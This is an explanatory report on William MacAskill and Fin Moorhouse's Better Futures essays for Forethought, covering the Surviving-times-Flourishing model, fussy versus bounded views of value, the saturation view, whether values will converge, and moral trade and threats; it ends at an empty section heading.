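# Forethought's Better Futures series on value convergence, moral trade and viatopia

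## The series and its claim that a great future is a narrow target

Better Futures is a series of essays on the long-run future that the philosopher William MacAskill released in August 2025 through Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Its central claim is that humanity could avoid extinction, grow rich and live in peace, and still end up with a small fraction of the value it might have achieved.

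Forethought's list of MacAskill's work dates every essay in the series to 3 August 2025. MacAskill wrote three of them alone: the introduction, "Persistent Path-Dependence" and "How to Make the Future Better". Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, co-wrote "No Easy Eutopia" and "Convergence and Compromise", and Philip Trammell co-wrote a supplement that states the basic case more formally. MacAskill (2025) announced the series a day later in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* and said it had taken something like eight years. More essays followed in 2026, including one on "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

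### Surviving and Flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as from extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a loss. The two can be multiplied because a future without survival has roughly zero value.

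The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia, or near-best future, has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth, on average, 10% of the best feasible one. MacAskill describes numbers like these as close to his own view. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Eliminating all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making any surviving future the best feasible one, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. The ratio rises to 361 if the survival chance is 95% and a surviving future is worth 5%, and to 9,801 if those figures are 99% and 1%.

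Nobody can completely remove the risk to survival or perfect the future, and perfecting the future looks much less realistic. MacAskill therefore also compares smaller improvements. Raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival, and one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight points of Surviving. But each point of Flourishing may take more effort to gain. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against the whole perspective, and so claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark" of priority. He counts neglect in favour of work on improving the future, since most people already have strong selfish and moral reasons to avoid near-term catastrophe and few have any to perfect the distant future.

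All of this depends on Flourishing being low, which requires both that great futures are rare among the futures we might drift into and that people are unlikely to steer towards them deliberately. "No Easy Eutopia" defends only the first claim. The rarity of great futures is not by itself a reason to expect that we will miss them. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight.

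### Common-sense utopia and its hidden flaws

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by observing that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid hierarchy. Often even the victims did not see these arrangements as wrong. Today's world is also deeply flawed according to most moral views, though for incompatible reasons. A cosmopolitan points to the millions of children who die each year of preventable disease, an opponent of abortion to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and an animal advocate to the tens of billions of animals living in misery on farms.

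MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" to test the natural reply that wealth and technology will solve most of these problems. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all extremely happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Many people would call that about as good as things can get, but they list several ways in which it might still lose most of its potential value without anyone living there noticing.

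One example concerns digital beings, minds that run on computers and might vastly outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they own software today, they could be far worse off than they might have been, even if they do not suffer. But if they have full rights, their fast-growing population would soon hold most of the votes, and on views that give human values special importance, the future could then lose almost everything worthwhile.

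That last worry divides people who otherwise agree about AI. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, opened a week of debate about the series on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 April 2026. In the accompanying *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasted two attitudes. On a "humanity forever" view, a great future keeps recognisably human values, and a world run by AI successors seems empty even if they reflect carefully and do nothing offensive. Others think that a great future must differ radically from the present, including in who lives there and what they value. Both camps want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they might disagree profoundly about what should happen once it is avoided, and each could regard the other's success as the loss of most of what matters.

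A future could also go wrong on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a future with a hundred billion people could miss most of the possible value, because the resources of other galaxies could support vastly more. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its total wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if it falls short, so filling those galaxies with happy but very short-lived beings could make the world worse. Dividing up the resources of space poses a similar problem. First come, first served might give nearly everything to a few aggressive claimants, and equal shares might go to people who waste them. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left alone, which other views would count as wasting most of its value.

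These cases show that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, but they do not show that common-sense utopia is flawed on any particular view. Someone who is confident that small populations are fine, and that freedom and happiness are nearly all that matters, can read the whole list without being persuaded.

### Value as a product of factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a single flaw could make a future much less valuable because value may behave like a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the ideal because it lacked diversity, despite scoring well on the other two factors.

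In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, a future's value is the product of several factors, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.5 to the fifth power, about 0.03, and three futures in four fall below 0.034. The example takes the 99.9th centile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future, and just over 1.5% of futures reach half of that (own calculation; the essay does not give the share). This is slightly inconsistent with the formal definition, which uses the 99.99th centile, about 0.64. Only 0.6% of futures reach half of that value. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest 1% as a rough line below which mostly-great futures count as very unlikely, so their example falls below the line only if the 99.99th centile is used.

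This model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent, and there is reason to doubt it. A society thoughtful enough to treat digital beings well is probably more likely than most to get population ethics right too. In the extreme case, a single factor, such as collective wisdom, settles all five questions, and value is that factor raised to the fifth power. The mean then rises to 1/6, and about 13% of futures are mostly great (again this report's own calculation), which is a fairly wide target. The opening comparison is more robust. With Flourishing at 1/6 and survival at 80%, perfecting the future would still be worth 20 times as much as ending all risk. The results also depend on the number of factors, which nobody knows. With ten independent factors, the mean would fall to about 0.001.

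James Brobin, whose *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026) ranks the series among the most important works on longtermism, objects instead that the model leaves out every future worse than extinction, because numbers between 0 and 1 never multiply to less than 0. Brobin thinks such futures are easy to imagine, for instance if humanity spread suffering wildlife across the universe or gave digital beings no moral consideration. In that case, giving humanity more power could do harm.

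Moorhouse, replying to a related question in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, agreed that the series does not discuss negative futures. He said this was to keep the argument focused, and that neither author thinks such futures are very unlikely or not worth attention. MacAskill writes in the series that bads should get perhaps four to ten times the weight of goods, but that he expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. Brobin's point does not support the idea that a great future is easy to reach, since including negative futures only lowers the average. But it does affect which plans look good, because a plan that makes civilisation larger or more capable looks good in a model where value cannot fall below zero, and may look bad if value can be negative.

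### What it means for one future to be half as good as another

The product model shows what a fragile future would look like. To find out whether value really works this way, MacAskill and Moorhouse sort moral views into fussy ones, on which few likely futures are mostly great, and easygoing ones, on which many are. In judging which futures are likely, they assume that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is in fact best.

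MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to define how much better one future is than another. Eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if a coin toss between eutopia and extinction is better than getting that other future for certain. So anyone who denies that eutopia is easy must hold that a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this is far from obvious.

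The contrary intuition is strong, and MacAskill shares it. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he and Guive Assadi write that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it would justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia and accepting a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. One reply in the series is that the gamble could be better and still be wrong to take, because it may be wrong to run such risks with other people's lives. This answers the intuition only in part, since the gamble seems worse as well as wrong. But refusing the gamble implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the better future, and it would have to be worth half to count as mostly great.

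Another objection is that some moral views do not rank all outcomes. The method requires the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. A person might reasonably think that a future rich in knowledge is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a future rich in friendship. On such a view, "half the value of the best feasible future" may have no definite meaning. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the requirement a very substantive assumption and leave the alternatives to later work. The requirement does not exclude non-consequentialists, who can rank outcomes by goodness and still deny that we should always bring about the best one.

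### Linear and bounded views

On a linear view, the most value attainable grows in proportion to the resources used. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. The affectable universe, the part a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, contains about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

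MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that scale is not enough for a great future. They think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so most resources must go to something very close to the single best use. Their evidence is suggestive at most. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have similarly lopsided distributions, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but we can infer little from either fact about what an advanced civilisation could build. Their better argument is that if the distribution of value across uses of resources might be very lopsided, the expected distribution is lopsided too.

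Fractions like one 20-billionth can mislead, as Moorhouse pointed out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. A future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be far better than the world today, with real joy and discovery, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. The fraction measures how much value remains to be gained, which helps in setting priorities but is a poor guide to how anyone should feel about such a world.

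Bounded views hold that value cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most bounded views are fussy too, although such views seem to suit someone who thinks common-sense utopia is nearly ideal. It matters what the ceiling applies to.

If the view applies to the value of the whole universe, it behaves like a linear one. The universe is enormous, perhaps infinite, and probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total value only slightly. A short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight.

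If the bound applies to the difference that humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines goods and bads. Take a simple bounded curve such as x/(1 + x), and compare a world with ten units of good and one of bad to a world with five units of good and no bads. Applying the curve to goods and bads separately gives the first world 10/11 − 1/2, about 0.41, and the second 5/6, about 0.83. Subtracting the bads before applying the curve gives the first world 9/10, which is higher than the second world's 5/6.

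Separate aggregation makes a view extremely sensitive to bads. Suppose a common-sense utopia confined to a single star gets halfway to the ceiling, and a civilisation fills all 10^22 stars of the affectable universe and gets everything right except for one part in 10^22. That part is one star system's worth of bads, which by symmetry goes halfway to the floor. Even with goods at their maximum, the future scores no more than 1 − 0.5, so any larger share of bads would spoil it. On a view that gives bads more weight than goods, an even smaller share would spoil the future.

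Joint aggregation does produce an easygoing view, because plenty of good can cancel a fair amount of bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several costs:

- A future whose vast goods and vast bads exactly cancel is as good as extinction. Add a single common-sense utopia around one star and it becomes mostly great.
- If there is no floor on how bad things can get, or a very low one, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, and the view may favour extinction.
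- Any view that looks only at humanity's difference can prefer one option to another even though the other gives at least as good a chance of the universe reaching any given level of value.

Easygoing views are therefore rare and have implications that are hard to accept. So do linear views, which imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds this harder to accept than the implications of joint aggregation has a reason to keep an easygoing view, no matter how many similar views are fussy. Moorhouse seems to allow for this. A list of coherent positions in the April thread includes that of someone who does not care about scale and would be satisfied if their own corner of the universe went well and the rest avoided anything repugnant. Moorhouse thinks such positions are less tenable than they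 first appear, but "not totally doomed".

People who are unsure which of these views is right have to compare them on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the conclusion. If they give equal credence to each of one linear and two bounded views, and set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on all three, common-sense utopia is worth about 0.53, just above the threshold for a mostly-great future. MacAskill and Moorhouse find other methods more plausible, such as equalising how widely values vary on each view. These methods give the linear view more weight and make the combined view fussy again.

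### The saturation view

In April 2026 MacAskill proposed a theory of population ethics that does not fit neatly into this classification. Forethought's draft *The Saturation View*, which grew out of his joint work with Christian Tarsney, starts from what he calls the monoculture problem. On almost every existing theory, the best use of fixed resources is to find the most efficient kind of happy life and copy it over and over. MacAskill finds this implausible, and his theory treats variety as valuable in itself.

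The theory treats all possible types of experience as points on a landscape, with similar types close together. Each experience adds intensity at its own point and in a small area around it. A curve with a ceiling then converts intensity into value, so the first few experiences of a type count for much more than the trillionth near-copy. In symbols, the value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

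where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience around type s, φ is the curve, and C(s) is the most value available at that point. In a toy version with nine cells, endless copies of one life can never be worth more than 6, while a varied population can approach 9.

The saturation view is a bounded view of the whole world that counts goods and bads separately. The reasoning in "No Easy Eutopia" implies that it should behave like a linear view, because humanity is such a small part of the universe. But that reasoning assumes a single curve applied to one total. The saturation view applies the curve region by region, so alien lives reduce the value of human lives only where the two are alike. Where they do not overlap, humanity's contribution adds to the rest and can approach its own ceiling. A view that is bounded over the universe is therefore not always linear in practice.

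Under this theory, a great future is still a narrow target, at least on MacAskill's preferred settings. He suggests that getting close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, which a hundred billion people at a time would not approach. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers, he said that the theory can look roughly like the total view in most scenarios up to cosmic scale. A mostly-great future would still need vast resources, as well as great variety. The target does widen in one respect, because many different excellent uses of resources would count, and no single arrangement has to be found and repeated. The extreme sensitivity to bads also goes away, since one star system's worth of suffering would cover very little of the landscape.

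MacAskill considers the theory's handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. Once enough suffering of a certain kind exists, more of the same adds almost nothing to the badness of the world, so in some situations adding any amount of further suffering along with one barely good life would be better than doing nothing. The theory also faces a difficulty if the universe is infinite. Other civilisations may then already have saturated the whole landscape, in which case, on the simplest version of the theory, nothing humanity did could make the world better or worse. Extinction and the best feasible future would have the same value, and there would be no scale on which to measure Flourishing. MacAskill leans towards a version that uses infinitesimal quantities, on which humanity's contribution would still make a difference, though an infinitely small one.

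## Whether people's values will converge on what is best

If a great future is a narrow target, humanity will probably reach it only by aiming at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines how likely that is. It first distinguishes two ways of wanting the good. People want the good *de dicto* if they want whatever turns out to be good. They want it *de re* if they want a particular thing that is in fact good, such as an end to poverty. People who fight poverty want the good de dicto only if they would switch to something else on learning that it was better.

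Many academic philosophers consider the de dicto motive (wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be) an implausible kind of fetish. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that without it, people would hit a narrow target only by coincidence.

Widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or WAM-convergence, would mean that most people with power came to hold the right moral view and wanted to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether this would happen under reasonably good conditions. In those conditions, no early decision rules out the best futures, evolutionary competition does not take the choice away from people, and no false idea becomes dominant because it spreads easily. They assume that WAM-convergence under these conditions would produce a mostly-great future.

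*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that a surprising number of people who read early drafts thought even a global dictator, given good conditions, would probably work out which futures are best, come to want them and bring one about. Some of these readers did not even believe in objective moral facts. A commenter on MacAskill's announcement of the series similarly wrote that most humans in charge of the future would favour flourishing if they had long enough to think about it. Another commenter answered that people have very different ideas of what flourishing is. Those differences matter more than the shared support for flourishing if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best.

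### Present agreement and past progress

People with very different worldviews agree on a lot. They value health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their disputes, including some over euthanasia, are about consequences rather than values. But health and wealth are useful for almost any aim, so we can learn little from this agreement about what people ultimately want. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support better hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might build lives of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in them, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

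Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Past moral progress may be weaker evidence for convergence than it looks. Over the last few centuries attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved, and most dictatorships now present themselves as democracies. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who grew up with modern values will naturally see history as progress towards those values. The trend might also have causes that will not last. Liberal values may have spread because of which countries industrialised first and which won the Second World War, because they suit economies that depend on human labour, or because countries that trade with each other have reasons to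 conform. None of these causes would keep improving values after AI had replaced human labour.

Not every change has been for the better. A total utilitarian could count smaller families as an enormous loss of happy lives. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills over 70 billion land animals a year.

The most convincing point about convergence in the Better Futures series is that moral progress often happened because groups that suffered discrimination protested, went on strike and persuaded others to treat them better. Chickens cannot do this, and neither can people who will never exist unless someone decides to create them. Designers could make digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. Many of the moral questions that matter most for the long-run future are about beings like these.

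The world's values may not even be converging. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries that had taken part in the World Values Survey more than once between 1981 and 2022. For the 40 values questions included in every wave, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the country averages spread at each wave. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, including by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people naming obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

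Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and everyone else, and it slowed over time. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and there was no general trend within countries. Some gaps widened even though both sides moved in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, for example, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada. This is compatible with Hong Kong eventually catching up.

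MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the study only in a footnote and say they have not vetted it. It counts against the idea that growing wealth leads every society to the same values. But it measured national populations' ordinary opinions on 40 questions, and those opinions are weak evidence about what people would believe after long reflection.

### Advice, wealth and patience

Superintelligent AI could change this by making reflection much easier. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the greatest human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, meaning that they can barely do philosophy at all. AI advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and point out errors in their reasoning, and each person could run billions of simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years.

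People would still have to want the results of ethical reflection. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but rarely whether it is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example that you might buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. They suspect that the most common attitude today would be to dismiss reflection on the good as confusing or senseless, to assume that it would hardly change one's views, or to see one's idealised self as unpleasantly alien. They cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, which discusses an imagined idealised self called "Galaxy Joe".

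Another argument for optimism is based on wealth. People's selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner than their altruistic ones, so a very rich person with even a slight wish to do good might spend nearly everything on it. The footnotes to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* express this as U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is what people get for themselves, y is what they give to altruistic causes, and f rises more slowly as x grows. If f(x) is 100 ln x, for example, people spend their first 100 units on themselves and give away the rest, so someone with 100 units gives nothing and someone with a million gives 99.99%.

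MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that most resources will go towards whichever desires are slowest to be satisfied, but they doubt that these will be altruistic. Someone might want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, a collection of galaxies, or larger works of art than a rival has. Others might devote all their resources to a mistaken ideology.

They also estimate how much billionaires give. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% real return would yield $800 billion a year, and they donate around $50 billion, or about 6% of that income. But billionaires reinvest most of their income, and giving makes up perhaps 20–50% of what they spend. This weakens the evidence considerably, because the argument from abundance is about how people divide money between themselves and others, and reinvested money has not yet gone to either. The figures do at least show that great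 wealth has not led billionaires to give away most of their annual income.

OscarD, a commenter on the essay's summary, suggested that richer and happier people would have more time and capacity to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that for the very rich, thinking about ethics still competes with other uses of leisure time.

Altruists might also gain influence through patience. People who care about the distant future save more and may have more children, so people with their values could eventually control most resources. But patient people can be selfish or misguided, and the most important decisions may be made before altruists' share of resources has grown enough to matter.

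### The dilemma about moral truth

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument tries to show that WAM-convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral facts.

Moral realists think there are objective moral truths. If they are right, careful thinkers might well come to agree on these truths, but the truths could be very far from what people now want. According to internalism, believing that something is right necessarily gives a person some motivation to do it. People might then avoid learning an unwelcome truth, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If the opposing view, externalism, is correct, everyone could accept the truth and feel no urge to act on it.

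This half of the argument is weaker. An independent moral truth could be alien, but realism doesn't require it to be, and "Convergence and Compromise" itself says that WAM-convergence is more likely if realism is true. The paper also allows that on strong forms of realism, reflection might create a desire for the good de dicto in people who did not start with one.

Antirealists deny that such facts exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on subjectivism, the view that the better outcome is the one a person prefers, or would prefer after some ideal process of reflection. On this view, what is good is much closer to what each person wants, but people have less reason to converge on the same values.

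Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. Derek Parfit observed that quenching a thirst, solving a puzzle and knowing that one's child is happy seem to share no distinctive quality. Other moral views leave even more to settle, such as how to trade one good off against another. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these choices "free parameters". Reflection also has free parameters, including how much weight to give intuition relative to simplicity and how far a person is willing to move from their starting point. MacAskill and Moorhouse again cite Carlsmith for a sustained argument along these lines.

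An antirealist could answer that all minds are drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, which might provide a common standard. But people value sad films and exhausting exercise, so what they value often differs from what attracts them.

Some readers replied instead that, after reflection, they expected to want other people's wants to be satisfied, especially those of people similar to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is a reason to expect some convergence, but they doubt the preference would survive, because both parties would have changed enormously by then. They compare it to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever. The comparison works well against goodwill that depends on similarity, but less well against a general wish for everyone, however strange, to get what they want. Even so, people with that general wish would still have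 to agree on whose wants count and by how much.

MacAskill says readers who dislike realist language can take "correct ethics" to mean what they would think after ideal reflection. Most of the arguments still work on this reading, but it assumes antirealism, under which the case for convergence is weaker.

### Reflection as a random walk

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. People today have done so little moral reflection that this may be the only reason their values agree.

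A footnote makes this precise by modelling each person's views as an independent random walk (Brownian motion) in two dimensions. The expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, and is always √2 times the expected distance of either from their shared starting point. Both results hold in any number of dimensions, so they don't depend on the choice of two, which OscarD said was unjustified and Moorhouse agreed was arbitrary.

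The more important assumption is that nothing pulls people's views together. Suppose that each person's views also tend to return to one common point, with a pull proportional to their distance from it. The expected gap between two people then levels off at a size proportional to 1/√k, where k is the strength of the pull. Even a weak pull would prevent endless divergence, but halving the remaining gap would take a pull four times as strong. Whether people would end up close enough depends on how narrow the target is.

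The model therefore illustrates the antirealist half of the dilemma but doesn't independently support it. *Science informed normativity*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong whose author leans towards expecting divergence, describes how values could either diverge or converge when people rethink their basic concepts. Small differences in values might grow, but values that started far apart might also turn out to refer to different aspects of the same thing.

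Several people have argued that there is a pull towards convergence. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith held that fully rational people would converge in what they want, and found some support for this in the way moral arguments have tended to produce agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, a paper on such historical arguments, concludes that a trend towards agreement is not enough to defend moral realism without a historical account of why it happened. In the Mormon case, for example, agreement owed more to federal pressure than to better reasons.

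OscarD suggested that values might converge because, although most people follow the ethics of polite society, a few actively look for what is right and could slowly influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better views are also more persuasive, and that bad ideas may spread more easily. OscarD answered that some push towards the truth would remain even if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated, and that simple, popular ideas might come close to a complicated truth.

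That is a reasonable case for continued moral progress, but it depends on there being a moral truth for the few to find. Even then, on a fussy view of value, coming close to that truth could still mean losing most of the value.

### Three scenarios and the case for seeking power

Pessimism about convergence seems to have an ugly implication. If nobody else will come to share your values, the best way to get a good future by your own lights might be to gain as much power as you can. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this by comparing three scenarios:

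- Almost no convergence: beings with different preferences hardly ever come to agree, even under good conditions.
- Human convergence: humans generally come to agree with each other, but not with aliens or AIs.
- Broad convergence: a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs come to agree.

Many people believe in human convergence, but MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it less likely than the other two. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same tiny target. Convergence would have to come from something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for the right view, which should also affect other intelligent beings.

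Their numerical argument first assumes that values barely converge. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all of it. That fraction is larger than your share of power because you might influence a major decision or trade with others. If a lifetime of successful power-seeking multiplied your power by a hundred, the future would reach a millionth of that value, a gain of about one part in a million.

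Suppose instead that convergence is broad, with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand would also gain one part in a million, and raising Flourishing by one part in a million would gain nearly as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person who devoted their life to either could do better than that without seeking power.

This comparison assumes that full value is worth the same in both scenarios. MacAskill's more personal reason for thinking it is worth less without convergence is that he would then probably care less about cosmic scale. The comparison also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks broad convergence is a tenth as likely as almost no convergence would need to have ten times as much effect under broad convergence to make up for the difference.

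The researcher Carl Shulman reached a similar conclusion in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). If value is extremely fragile, even a tenfold improvement might only take the future from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth. Shulman therefore thought it much more valuable to protect worlds that would otherwise converge, such as by preventing a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill agreed when optimism about the future comes from expecting people to converge on the right view, but not when it comes from an easygoing moral theory, because full value on one theory may not be worth as much as full value on another.

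MacAskill and Moorhouse note in a footnote that the argument against power-seeking does not work for people who are already extremely powerful, who are also the people best placed to seize control of the future. Suppose someone holds 1% of all power, could raise that to 10%, and expects the value of the future, by their own standards, to match their share. With almost no convergence, the extra power would raise that value by nine percentage points. Under broad convergence, with the numbers above, ending all risk to survival would raise it by only two.

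## What trade and compromise between moral views could achieve

Even if most people never adopt the right moral view, a minority who do might bring about a great future by trading with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is the most likely way to reach a great future. They start from partial AM-convergence, in which a minority, but at least one person in a million, come to hold the right view and want to use most of their resources to act on it.

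In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that fight poverty, but thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they value much more. People with directly opposed views can trade too. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and another plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity, the donations roughly cancel out, and both may prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam.

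Ord thought lack of trust was the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Penalties can deter cheating, but no contract can establish what Paul would have done without the deal. Partly for this reason, Ord doubted that the gains from moral trade could match those from ordinary trade.

### A deal over the galaxies

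MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much larger gains in a technologically advanced future. Forethought's "Convergence and Compromise" gives an example in which most people would be nearly satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible. The majority turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. The utilitarians give up only about one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority give up almost nothing they care about. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggested that each side in such a deal might get 99.99% of what it would want if it controlled everything.

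Deals like this work because groups want different things. Some might want rocky planets to live on, and others to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some might care mostly about the solar system or about people alive now, while others don't mind where or when they receive resources. Groups also differ in their attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced society may be unable to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so cautious groups could trade their claims to such galaxies for safer ones.

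Two groups can also share the same resources if a "hybrid good" satisfies both. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

Superintelligent AI could make these deals easier to find and enforce. Huge numbers of AI delegates could search for bargains with little effort, and contracts might become impossible to break. That would prevent cheating, but neither side could tell from a contract what the other would have done without it.

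### Why linear views gain little

The Milky Way deal depends on one group being easy to satisfy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill contrasted it with a deal between two kinds of utilitarian who disagree about which experiences are best. Suppose each group controls half of all resources and sees no value in the other's project. Without trade, each gets half of what it wants. To improve on that, the groups would need a hybrid life that was more than 50% as good as the best possible life on both views, and even a perfect hybrid would only double the value. If each group thought the other's favourite life was a tenth as good as its own, the hybrid would have to be more than 55% as good.

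MacAskill guesses that such hybrids usually don't exist. His guess relies on the same weakly supported assumption about lopsided value as "No Easy Eutopia". Views that look alike can be especially hard to reconcile. For example, two people who value worship but believe in different gods may each gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with each other.

The prospects of a linear view therefore depend mainly on how much its supporters own before they trade. Linear values are rare today, and altruists are unusually likely to hold them. But reflection and great wealth could give many other people linear preferences, some of them selfish. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about 1% of this group.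 They would make up half of it only if one person in 20 were altruistic, and they would still have to agree on what is best.

### Threats

The possibility of bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob complies, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

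Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats in the most harmful way possible. According to a footnote in MacAskill's series, if goods and bads count equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of value, one from the good those resources could have done and one from the harm they do. If bads count 100 times as much as goods, the future becomes worse than extinction. MacAskill himself weights bads four to ten times as heavily as goods, which implies a loss of 5 to 11 points. At a weight of ten, threats would have to consume about 4.5% of all resources to bring an otherwise perfect future below the "mostly great" threshold.

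Threats can also do damage even when nobody carries them out. People with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, and others could then extort most of their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent this while being stable and acceptable to everyone.

Ord anticipated a milder version of the problem, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. He thought this could reduce the gains from moral trade but was unlikely to make trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay. That is less reassuring about threats, because Alice can threaten Bob without waiting for him to make an offer. In the interview, MacAskill called extortion and blackmail his biggest worry about a future of widely distributed power and trade. The 1% figure is only an illustration, because he and Moorhouse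 say they haven't studied threats in depth and there is little public research. Research is scarce partly because spreading knowledge of the subject could make threats more likely.

### Which views can expect a mostly-great future

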